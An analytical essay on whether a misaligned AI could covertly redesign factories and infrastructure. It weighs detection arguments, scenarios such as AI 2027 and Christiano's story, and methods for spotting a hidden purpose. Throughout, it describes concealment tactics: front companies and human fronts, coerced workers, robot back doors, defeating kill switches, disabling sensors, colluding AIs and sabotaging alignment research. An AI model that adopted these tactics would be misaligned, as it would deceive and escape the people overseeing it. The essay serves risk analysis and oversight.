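# Could a misaligned AI redesign factories and infrastructure without being noticed?

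## What a covert redesign of the physical world would involve

Factories, ports and power stations depend on people who know how to keep the equipment running. To run them without those people, an AI system could either acquire their knowledge or change the sites so that this knowledge matters less. The second approach, physical redesign, means changing plants, supply chains or infrastructure so that machines can operate them with little human help. Companies already do a good deal of this for commercial reasons. The worry in AI safety is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might make such changes for its own ends and conceal them.

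Nobody has documented an AI covertly redesigning factories or infrastructure, so any judgement about whether a redesign could stay hidden rests on argument and on related cases. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described what such an AI might work towards: a population of AI systems, with the chips, power supply and robots that support it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra added that present systems clearly lack the abilities this would take.

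### What the workers know

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell." Cyclists stay upright by making small steering corrections that they can seldom describe, and a correct account of angular momentum will not teach a beginner to balance. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that one office could in principle collect general scientific knowledge, but that much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local, like a farmer's knowledge that one corner of a field drains badly.

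The usual reason to doubt that any planner, human or machine, could run an economy from a distance is that people cannot tell the planner what they are unable to put into words. Cosmos Institute argues that speed was never the obstacle, in answer to Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who believed that a computer could solve the market's equations in under half a second. Recording people helps less than it seems to, because somebody must choose what to record, and that choice depends on the same unstated judgement. The file on a bank loan, for example, may hold the transcript and the accounts but leave out the handshake. Some knowledge does not exist until someone takes a risk. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the company learned otherwise only by selling the Walkman.

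Self-driving cars are a problem for this argument, because Polanyi held that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. The institute replies that driving happens in a constrained physical space with few possible actions, whereas a bank manager assessing a borrower has to interpret a human situation. That may be right, but it weakens the argument for factories, since running a bottling line is much more like driving than like interviewing a borrower. The barrier therefore looks high for an AI that would plan an economy and lower for one that would run a plant, though somebody would still have to deal with the plant's suppliers, inspectors and repair contractors.

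People disagree about how much lower. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings prevent a certain fault on one machine. An AI that had read every textbook would lack the same knowledge. Lee had earlier argued more generally, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, that for most important tasks knowledge matters at least as much as computing power, and that one kind of knowledge can't substitute for another.

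Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this know-how by reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), because automating the Taiwanese worker's job would be profitable. Or the systems may instead become capable enough to learn the job without such training, by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first, and improving through trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace a chip plant's staff. Doing so would save some thousands of salaries, but the plant would not run dramatically faster if people are not what limits its output. He also guessed that most routine tasks in chip plants are already automated, and that the remaining staff fix machines using knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Cotra replied that the gain lies in building more plants, since AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip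 manufacturer. Lee accepted that people would push for this. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, then asked about the many upstream components that nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra pointed to general-purpose robots, which she had earlier said are not very useful at present.

Neither Lee nor Cotra had measurements. Lee said he did not know the industry well enough for a strong view, and Cotra said she would like to see someone map which steps of chip and power production still need a person. So their forecasts are far apart: she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while his median is fifty. Of Cotra's two answers, learning by trial and error is more relevant to a covert AI because it does not require a company to do the training. But experiments on a working production line spoil product and break machines, and people tend to ask what caused the damage.

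### Changing the place instead

Lee also mentioned in passing that cheap robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines to have "bigger knobs." *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, by the economist David Autor (2014), had already described this approach in more general terms. According to a passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor, when nobody can state the rules of a task, engineers can either build machines that infer the rules from data, which is roughly what Cotra expects, or make the surroundings regular enough for a fairly inflexible machine to cope. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses pinball to explain why the second approach works. An expert player keeps the ball in the part of the table where the flippers have control, rather than predicting every bounce.

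States were managing places from records long before computers. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) wrote about legibility, the degree to which someone who is not there can read and manage a place or process from records (and nowadays from sensors). His best-known example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials cared about one number, the yearly revenue from timber, and the old mixed forest made it hard to calculate. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk abreast through a sample plot carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree and worked out the count from the nails left over. Mathematicians then calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree and drew up tables.

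After measuring the forest, the foresters changed it to suit their tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species (often to one) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. A crew with little skill or experience could now do the work by following a few standard rules, and in the extreme case a chief forester could assess the forest from his office. Nobody had recorded what the old woodsmen knew, but growing timber no longer depended on it.

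The political theorist Jacob T. Levy (2010) pointed out in *Letters to the Editor* that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping the world until they can know it, and that they often succeed well enough for their purposes. An AI short of know-how could try the same. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, the political scientist Henry Farrell left open whether machine learning can take in tacit knowledge better than rule books did. If it can, an AI would need to change less of the world.

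Scott reports that the single-species stands grew splendidly in the first generation and declined in the second, and that the harm took about a century to show clearly. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he explains that clearing away underbrush and litter had thinned out the plants, insects and birds on which the soil depended, none of which appeared in the tables. A factory is simpler than an old forest, so the damage may not be comparable in scale, and the Prussian state worked openly and with legal authority. But the method works the same way in both cases and has the same weakness. A simplified place can fail because of something its designers left out of the records, and then someone with the old knowledge has to be found.

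Besides being legible to a machine, a place must let the machine act in it. In *Enveloping the World*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) calls fitting the surroundings to the machine "enveloping", after the robotics term "envelope", the three-dimensional space within a robot's reach. *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2015) gives the dishwasher as an example. Engineers built a closed box in which very simple movements get plates clean, rather than a robot that stands at the sink. Floridi attributes the yearly improvement in driverless cars largely to surroundings that suit them better, and he suggests half-jokingly that people may end up with round walls and high-legged furniture to suit robot vacuum cleaners.

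Floridi was describing ordinary technology and did not apply his idea to a misaligned AI. He dismissed talk of a super-AI taking over the world as unrealistic speculation. Still, his remark that people have been enveloping the world "without fully realising it" is relevant to whether such a redesign could be concealed. Autor was more doubtful about how widely the method works. According to IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he thought both of his paths were less successful than they look, and one of the leading examples he examined was Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots.

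### A plant before and after

At a small chemical works that fills drums with solvent, for example, very little of how the work gets done is in the manual. The drums arrive in several sizes, on whatever pallets the supplier had, and a forklift driver finds room for them. An operator opens a hand valve by feel, listens to the pump, remembers that one gauge reads low in cold weather, and steps over a pipe to reach the filling head.

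After a redesign, the supplier uses a single standard container with fixed lifting points and a scannable tag. Carts steer by markers on the floor. Sensors for pressure, temperature and vibration replace an operator listening to the machines, and motors turn the valves on signals that can come from the next room or another continent. The filling line is behind a wall and has no walkway, since nobody has to reach it. When a pump fails, a machine replaces the whole unit instead of a person repairing it in place. Each of these changes removes a point at which a person used judgement. Actual conversions range from adding a few sensors to an old line to replacing everything in the building.

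An AI trying to hide its work would face different problems converting an existing plant than building a new one. An existing plant already has a building, a power connection, permits and supplier accounts, but it also has workers who would see the changes and whose knowledge the conversion would need. A new plant can be designed without the walkways from the start, and it has no long-time workers to wonder about the changes. But its builders need land, power and permission, and nobody yet knows the plant's quirks. Collier remarked, in the conversation with Cotra and Lee, that attempts to bring chip-making back to America keep running into a shortage of trained people. An AI building a new plant would face the same shortage.

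### The circular start

A redesign lets machines do work that only people could do before, but at the outset the redesign itself is mostly work that only people can do. For example, someone has to crawl behind a tank to fit a motor to a valve. Someone also has to know that a gauge reads low in winter, or the new sensor will reproduce the error.

Scott describes a version of this difficulty in Cato Unbound. An outsider in a community he doesn't understand needs a "local tracker," an insider willing to share what he knows, but without an independent check, the guide can manipulate him. An AI starting a redesign would be in the same position, because its first picture of a plant would come from the plant's own engineers, who would leave things out and might be suspicious.

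Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI population would need to sustain it. Cotra imagined one kept going by millions of robots and about a thousand unskilled people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee thought the true number was far higher, possibly tens of millions, because the work is spread all over the world. Robots may do 99% of a job in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%, and the same goes for telephone poles, crawl spaces and logging sites. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She pointed out that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

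A converted machine shop can make parts for the next conversion, so each round should need fewer workers than the one before. Cotra also allows for a shortcut in which very capable systems develop tiny self-replicating machines, partly biological, and skip most of heavy industry. Even then, she pictures the systems beginning by directing humans and robots in laboratory research, so people are involved at the start on either route. Cotra accepts this and suggests that AIs might get the infrastructure they need by manipulating or coercing some humans, "perhaps in secret," as the AI does in the published scenario *AI 2027*. Keeping the redesign secret would then depend largely on what the people doing the work believe they are doing.

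### What can be hidden, and from whom

A redesign can be covert in three ways, and in practice one can occur without the others. An AI may conceal that the redesign exists, so that outsiders don't know about the site, or know about the site but not the sealed production line at the back of it. It may conceal the purpose, as when the factory in the example above automates in plain view and announces that it is doing so to cut labour costs. The managers may be telling the truth about why they approved the plan, even if the AI proposed it for a different reason. Or the AI may conceal who controls the redesign, as when a company with a registered address and human directors places the orders, but an AI drafts everything the directors sign.

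Detection has three steps. First, someone has to notice a signature, an observable trace such as a purchase, a permit, a power load or a pattern of heat. Then someone has to link the change behind it to an AI's own purpose. Finally, someone with the authority and the means has to act on it.

Hiding the existence of a large site is the hardest kind of concealment, and it requires everyone who worked there to stay silent. Hiding its purpose or controller leaves the site visible but keeps people from learning what it is for or who runs it. A neighbour, a grid operator and a tax inspector could each have an accurate record of a drum-filling plant and no reason to connect it with an AI. Even when nothing is hidden, attempts to stop the project can fail. An official may be sure who is behind a plant but lack the legal power to close it, or the region may by then depend on what it makes.

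## The view that large physical changes cannot be hidden

The bigger a redesign becomes, the more people can notice it. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks from new technology, made a version of this argument in 2023 to explain why so many accounts of an AI takeover rely on nanotechnology. By nanotechnology he meant microscopic machines that copy themselves. An AI that meant to do without people would need something that could replace their labour and grow unseen. Ordinary robots and factories might replace the labour, but Turchin thought people would see them being built and attack before the AI could finish.

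If people recognise the project when the infrastructure is only half built, the AI has revealed its hostility while it still depends on them. Until its robots can do everything, it needs human workers to keep the electricity on, and people can survive a long power cut better than it can. It also runs in a small number of data centres, which an opponent could bomb, sabotage or disconnect.

Turchin then sketched what an AI might do if nanotechnology proved impossible. It would take control of one country through human front men and have robots build more robots there, which he guessed might take about a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty. The work would be invisible at first and would tend to move underground. But the infrastructure would have to grow to something like the size of the world economy, and Turchin wrote only that hiding it could be difficult, a much weaker claim than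 that people would see it and attack. He also noted that an underground plant cannot use sunlight. It would need a grid connection, fuel deliveries or a reactor, each of which leaves detectable traces.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, came to a similar judgement about a different project. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes how he and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. One was to make a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year. The AI would have to control the chemical plants, evade international monitoring, persuade people to help, and hide its actions until it had succeeded. The team thought this extremely hard but did not rule it out. According to The Sociable, a technology news site,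 the RAND study lists the ability to hide intent and the ability to run large-scale chemical manufacturing as separate requirements. Large chemical plants already operate in plain view, so an AI might need to hide only what the gases were for.

### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

In a later post, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Turchin argued that secrecy would also slow an AI down. A misaligned AI that has escaped from its owners would, he says, have to hide from people and other AIs, improve itself to have any advantage over those AIs, and gather money, allies, computing power and robots for an eventual takeover. He thinks each of these tasks gets in the way of the others.

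Staying hidden conflicts with self-improvement. An AI improves substantially through large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity, and using these makes it easier to observe. An AI that gives up such runs to stay hidden falls behind competitors that keep training. A reader objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of those at Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two AI companies. Turchin accepted the point but replied that whoever provides the data centres presumably knows who is buying. Both may be right, since the two companies are publicly known but what they are training is secret. A hidden AI would also have to conceal the customer's identity, or find a customer with a respectable name to buy on its behalf.

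Self-improvement also competes with gathering resources, which Turchin regards as a distraction. Computing power that an AI uses to run a business or negotiate with allies is not available for training. This seems to be the weakest of the conflicts. An earlier draft by Turchin, *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* (2018), treats money, energy and allies as universal resources that an AI could use to improve itself further. Gathering resources might therefore delay self-improvement at first and speed it up later.

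The conflict between hiding and gathering resources applies most directly to factories. An AI that wants robots has to buy them or make them. If it buys them, the seller has a record of the order and somebody delivers the crates. If it makes them, it needs a building, machine tools, motors and power, which means dealing with more suppliers than if it had bought the robots. It could keep its purchases small, but then it would take a long time to get enough robots to matter.

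Turchin allows that a careful AI could alternate between periods of hiding, improving and gathering, but objects that this would take longer than it would for an AI with unlimited access to computing power. The delay would do no harm in a static world, but a rogue AI is competing with every other AI project. He calls it "just another AI startup with additional burdens", which are to hide its owners and its final goals.

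By contrast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an AI may be immortal, so it could spend years or decades building up resources and influence before doing anything openly hostile. Whether waiting helps the AI depends on how fast its competition grows. Suppose its chance of defeating human opposition doubles with each year of preparation, while the number of AIs competing with it triples. If each AI is equally likely to beat the others, its overall chance of success falls by a third every year it waits. If the number of competitors grows by only half each year, its chance rises by a third each year for as long as the doubling lasts. Nobody knows either rate, so the argument from competition shows that secrecy has a disadvantage, but not that an AI could not overcome it.

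Competing AIs may also notice the changes. An AI that would lose everything if another AI took over has a reason to expose it, and could earn some human trust by doing so. This is presumably part of why Turchin's rogue AI has to hide from other AIs as well as from people. Two such AIs might instead agree to keep quiet, though each would have to trust the other not to strike first.

All of this applies to an AI that has escaped. Turchin expects the escaped AI's main competitor to be an AI that pretends to be aligned and works with the owner of a large AI company, each hoping to gain power through the other. Such an AI can openly train on the company's chips and spend its money. The 2018 draft had already suggested that an AI aligned with its organisation might outperform a rebellious one, which must spend resources on escaping and hiding. The conflicts are therefore a serious problem for an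 AI that hides its existence, but much less of a problem for one that hides only its purpose.

### Would the owners notice?

An AI that stays inside a company still has to deceive the people who run it, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that it could. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he writes that powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long are "quite rare", and that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI are unlikely to miss a radical change in it. He was writing about sudden changes in an AI's abilities and goals, though, and made no claim about whether outsiders would notice a factory.

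*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes even the narrower claim. It argues that owners could fail to notice an AI's early growth even if the AI were not yet superintelligent, because developers do not know what their models can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards. Developers now test their models more, but a test of the software would not show the purpose of a pump order that the AI had drafted for a client. Owners could therefore monitor their AI conscientiously and still miss a redesign.

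Hanson also argues more generally, in a 2017 blog post called *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, that law, competition, social norms and politics already keep powerful organisations under control, even though outsiders know little about their inner workings. He thinks these checks could fail if one small AI project outgrew the rest of the world within hours to months, which he considers improbable. A factory programme would take much longer, so the checks would have time to work. But most of them depend on somebody feeling harmed, and a plant that pays its bills, obeys its permits and sells useful goods gives nobody a reason to sue or complain.

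### Witnesses at every site

Lee did not mention detection in his conversation with Cotra, but his point that physical work is spread across the world implies that secrecy would be hard, because whoever does the last 1% of the job at the mine in Chile also sees what the robots are doing.

Automation may not greatly reduce the number of people who could witness such changes. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee said he expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a person's job, hire someone for the rest, and then scale up the system. If machines take over 99% of the work and output grows a hundredfold, the industry still employs as many people as before. Lee thought tens of millions of people might be needed, which is far too many for a conspiracy. Even if the number fell to the thousands that Cotra has in mind, the conversion work would add more people.

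Dispersal also limits what each person can see. A mechanic at the Chilean mine would know about its new loaders but not about a valve factory in Poland whose orders had tripled. A redesign spread over 10,000 sites would have many witnesses, but nearly all of them would have seen only one ordinary modernisation project. To notice the redesign, somebody would have to collect their accounts and see a pattern in them.

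### The arithmetic of many observers

The intuition that someone is bound to notice has a simple mathematical form. Suppose *n* observers watch a site independently, and each has a chance *p* of noticing the change. One observer misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A group of observers can be fairly likely to notice a change even if each of them would probably miss it. A plant like the chemical works described earlier might have eight observers: the electricity company, the planning office, customs, the tax authority, an equipment supplier, an insurer, a neighbour and a worker. If each independently has a 20% chance of noticing, the chance that all eight miss the change is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 83%.

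The chance rises quickly as the number of sites grows, if each new site brings eight new observers:

| Chance that one observer notices | One site (8 observers) | Three sites (24 observers) | Ten sites (80 observers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 21% | 55% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% | 98% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for a covert redesign by an AI, but they show why people who hold this view emphasise scale. With ten sites, even observers who each have a 1% chance of noticing are together more likely than not to catch something. Workers raise the chance of detection further. If 1,000 workers each had a one in 1,000 chance of realising what they were part of and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. With 10,000 workers, it is above 99.9%.

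The formula assumes that the observers are independent, but eight offices that rely on one falsified register are closer to one observer than to eight. It also assumes that anyone who notices a change understands what it is. An electricity company will almost certainly notice that a factory's load has doubled, because it charges for the power, but it can bill for the extra power without knowing why the factory needs it. If only one in twenty of the observers who noticed a change also understood it, the effective value of *p* would fall from 20% to 1%, and the chance of catching a single site would drop from 83% to about 8%.

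### Infrastructure that looks peaceful

In the discussion of Turchin's 2023 argument, a reader described a secretive hedge fund, run by an AI, that buys companies and hands their decisions over to AI. The companies do better and their share prices rise, and the reader doubted that any lawmaker would try to stop it. Turchin conceded that an advanced AI would find a way to gain power without provoking airstrikes. It would appear to cooperate until it was strong enough to win, so its robots would have to look peaceful. He suggested that they might be efficient factory robots like Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing.

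Given that concession, the argument that people would see the infrastructure and attack it supports only the claim that they would see it. All eight observers might see the robot factory, and perhaps admire it, without having a reason to object. The argument is still strong against an AI that tries to hide the existence of a large site, although how strong depends on how often searchers have found hidden sites in practice.

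The AI has to do some work to keep up a peaceful appearance. A plant that claims to make robots for sale has to sell robots, or its accounts will look odd and somebody will ask where the output is going. It needs customers, spare parts and a repair service, which involve more people. But the sales also bring in money, and a successful manufacturer can buy machine tools and computing power without explaining why. An AI with a real business could gather resources openly, which would remove much of the conflict between gathering them and staying hidden.

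## The view that the redesign would be carried out in the open

Turchin conceded that an AI's robots would have to look peaceful until the AI was strong enough to win. Another reader of his 2023 argument thought the AI would not need secrecy. The reader wrote that if an AI could design a data centre that robots maintain, companies would be happy to buy and sell it, and would help with whatever the AI could not yet do. The robot part of the economy would outgrow the human part, and could then outbid people for security services, lobbying and media influence. When it expanded onto their land, people might feel more like tenants evicted by a powerful landlord than like the losers of a war. The reader compared this with the enclosures in early modern England, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had used in common.

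A second commenter blamed capitalists, who would remove workers from production step by step. The reader answered that workers would contribute too, by choosing goods made with AI for their lower price. If so, ordinary customers, managers and investors would pay for the redesign, and the AI would have to conceal only the redesign's purpose or who was really in charge. Several writers who have worked out how this might happen disagree about how much the AIs would have to plan in advance and what would stay hidden.

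### When the AIs have a plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that people would by default do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. He estimates that a company that had just trained the first AI with roughly human skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Companies and armies would then give such systems work in management, transport and defence. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to defeat humanity, and suggests that they would mostly behave well until they could win, like a population that avoids hopeless revolts.

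But Karnofsky thinks the AIs would have to hide some of what they did. If their aim became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs would want a "headquarters" where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could own the property on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. In this scenario, AI spreads through the economy publicly, but AIs secretly control at least one site, where suppliers and neighbours might notice something unusual.

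A misaligned AI might not need a secret headquarters, because governments might build the robots themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a "sudden robot coup" to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. In this scenario, the United States and China each build a vast autonomous army to compete with the other, and people on both sides are pleased with the result until the robots seize power. The coup might succeed even while people still believed that human forces were stronger, because the AIs could coordinate closely and use cyberattacks to disrupt the response.

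The scenario *AI 2027*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes the factories in more detail. In 2028 an AI called Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the US. Both countries set up special economic zones where an AI acts as central planner and officials waive the usual rules. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost jobs elsewhere move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the capacity makes consumer goods or weapons, but most of it makes more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

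The AI does not need to hide any buildings to do this. In a summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project writes that deploying the AI widely is easy because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways." The AI waits until 2030 to release biological weapons. By then, investors in the early zones have become trillionaires and most people believe that researchers have solved the problem of aligning AI.

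Other forecasters expect a similar start. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, describes AI first directing human labourers, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and later by nanotechnology. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, companies convert car factories to make robots, much as governments converted civilian industry in wartime. A government that wanted this done quickly would have good reason to announce it.

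These forecasts are not independent evidence that people would cooperate, because *AI 2027* cites Forethought's treatment and broadly agrees with it. *AI 2027* also compares its guesses about very capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that the scenario drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises and that every run of the exercise turns out differently. Players in a four-hour game may accept a factory zone more readily than people who live beside one.

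### When nobody has a plan

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a story in 2021 in which machine-learning systems start to run factories, warehouses and construction. Other systems design the plants and decide which ones to finance. The systems do not conspire in advance. For a while the boom makes sense to people, but then the designs become too complicated for them to evaluate, so they judge them by whether the products sell and the investments pay.

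Early frauds include a factory that colludes with its auditors. People respond by adding sensors and checks, and by penalising any system whose good results later turn out to be false. As a result, the systems learn to avoid anything that might later look bad. The automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and new industrial centres grow in places where few people live. Someone who takes a factory apart finds masses of robots whose function nobody can explain, and has to ask another machine whether the factory makes "widgets or weapons."

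People in the story are frightened, and for a time they could still shut everything down. But a country that did so alone would fall hopelessly behind in military power. Eventually the AI systems disable the sensors, seize the data centres and arrange for good news to be reported forever. Until then, the factories have no secret purpose of the sort Karnofsky imagines. The systems act only to ensure that no trouble appears in the records, and for years that leads them to do good work.

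Christiano wrote that the story assumes a more competent society and a harder alignment problem than he expects, so it isn't his prediction. In a later exchange he said that every machine in the story is misaligned, but that one of its least realistic features is the way the machines' aims follow naturally from their training.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. A company that insists on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that let AI choose investments and manage supply chains. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for human workers, but AI labour has few comparable costs. Consumer spending currently equals about 70% of US output, and pay for labour about 60%, so businesses need people both as customers and as workers. If AI took over the work, people would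 have less to spend, and more factories could end up serving other machines, even if each AI did exactly what its user asked.

In that case there is no covert redesign to detect. But the factories could look much the same as in the other versions, which would help any AI that did have a purpose of its own go unnoticed.

| Version | Who pays, and why | What stays hidden | How people lose control |
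|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's default | Companies, for profit | The AIs' shared aim and who controls their headquarters | The AIs act together once they are strong enough |
| Greenblatt's robot coup | Rival states, for defence | The robots' aim and any sabotage of the off switches | Robot armies seize power |
| *AI 2027* | States and investors, for defence and profit | The aim of the AI that plans the zones | The AI captures government and later kills people |
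| Christiano's story | Investors, companies and armies | Little, until the machines disable the sensors | Machines seize the sensors and data centres |
| Gradual disempowerment | Almost everyone, under competition | Nothing | Human influence shrinks without any single event |

### People who could refuse

An AI that works openly doesn't need to hide the site, but people can still refuse to let it build there. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people act on what they believe is happening. For example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. By the same reasoning, the public could turn against robot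 factories without any evidence of a plot. Jedlička uses history to show that such reversals are possible, but he doesn't use it to estimate how likely they are.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise, and answered that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions people might use to resist. That may be true late in the process, but early on the owners of ordinary factories and their workers still have money and votes.

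Jedlička's objection applies less to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which includes a good deal of opposition. In that scenario, a whistleblower leaks evidence in October 2027 that Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, may be misaligned. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using the system, because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, and *AI 2027* includes a second ending in which the United States does slow down.

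Most opposition would be more local than this. At the drum-filling plant from the earlier example, the owner would want to know when the new equipment would pay for itself. The union would bargain over jobs, and a regulator would check the solvent vapours. An insurer might ask how firefighters would reach a filling line that has no walkway. A competitor could complain to the authorities about the plant's subsidies or order the same machines. Any of them could delay the conversion without suspecting an AI, or approve it without learning what it was for.

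The AI could usually meet these objections by making concessions, but enough concessions would leave the owner with a modern factory that people can still run. A walkway for firefighters also lets maintenance workers in, and if the union insists on keeping a manual valve, someone can still shut off the flow by hand.

Unions would probably have the most influence at the beginning, when the conversion still depends on their members' work. *AI 2027* deals with this by supposing that displaced workers are paid very well to build the zones. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee said he hoped people would not put up with an AI telling them exactly what to do through an earpiece. High pay would persuade some people to accept it, but nobody has tried to run an industrial region this way.

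Even projects that people welcome can spread slowly. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years after he wrote that the robots seemed about to appear everywhere, the company had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. He also expects that once a humanoid robot works, it will take 10 to 20 years for there to be between 100 million and a billion of them. At the rate *AI 2027* imagines for the end of 2028, a million a month, making the first 100 million would take more than eight years, or a little over three if production doubled each year from that level. Throughout that time the AI would have to hide its purpose and keep its political support.

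### Control at the decisive moment

Designing a factory does not give an AI control of it. If the owners become alarmed, they can cancel orders, cut the power or send people in to stop the machines. An AI with a hidden purpose therefore needs a way to keep the machines working for it when people try to take them back.

Karnofsky suggests that unwitting manufacturers might build robots with back doors, hidden ways in that let the AIs take control. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt says a robot's off switch must be hard for a very capable AI to tamper with, but people must also be able to trigger it from a distance, so the AI must not be able to shield the robot from the signal. He calls this an awkward combination and thinks people might rely on switches that do not work well enough. However, unless the AI can defeat the switches through a fault they share, it has to deal with many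 separate designs, and an engineer might discover the tampering during a routine test.

An AI might not need to tamper with anything if it made people dependent on it. Another reader of Turchin's argument imagined robots in every factory and important piece of infrastructure. The reader suspected that a smart enough AI could get around any kill switch, and added that using one at that point would hurt people almost as much as it would hurt the AI. So even if the switch worked, the owners could understand what was happening and still decide not to press it.

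Turchin thought that a nuclear power that saw a misaligned AI taking over another country might respond with an all-out strike. A commenter replied that when an AI takes over decisions, nobody knows whether it is aligned. Managers hand over decisions one at a time because the AI makes better ones, so a government might never see a single event that justified an attack.

Greenblatt thinks it most plausible that the AIs would do nothing aggressive for a long time, while people gave them everything they needed. They would sabotage research into their own alignment but also produce cures and industrial growth. He adds that they might have reasons to strike earlier, such as the risk that developers will replace them with AIs that have different aims, or that people will get organised. He hopes people can create that kind of pressure, because an AI that has to act early might get caught.

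### Telling a hidden purpose from ordinary automation

A signature helps to attribute a plant to an AI's own purpose only if it is more likely when such a purpose exists. Suppose *H* means that the AI has a hidden purpose for the plant, *O* means that the plant is ordinary automation, and *E* is something an inspector finds. The odds of *H* against *O* then change as follows:

odds after finding *E* = odds before × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | *O*)

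A new power connection, a robot order or a sealed production line is about equally likely whether or not *H* is true, so the ratio is close to 1 and finding one barely changes the odds. Ten independent findings that were each 1.2 times as likely under *H* would together multiply the odds by about six, but any number of findings with a ratio of exactly 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

Evidence of hidden control would be much more informative. An owner who automates to save money still wants to be able to stop the plant, so a bypassed off switch is hard to explain as a business decision. Such evidence is not conclusive, because maintenance crews sometimes bypass safety equipment to save time, and suppliers may leave remote access open without telling the customer. An investigator would want to know whether the same undisclosed change appeared at otherwise unconnected plants designed by the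 same AI.

Designs that cost the owner more than necessary would also be suspicious, such as if an AI repeatedly recommended machines that need no human repair even where a repair crew would be cheaper. Investigators could give the same brief to human engineers or an unrelated AI and compare the designs. But an AI that anticipated this test could recommend the cheapest option and wait until robot repair cost less than human repair.

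Evidence might also come from the AI itself. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and find that the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting part of its ability into sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes are known to raise false alarms, and the company's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial. The scenario illustrates what such evidence might look like, but it doesn't show how well the methods would work. Still, the researchers become suspicious before anyone has built the economic zones, whereas an inspector touring a zone in 2028 would have seen only the factories that both governments had asked for.

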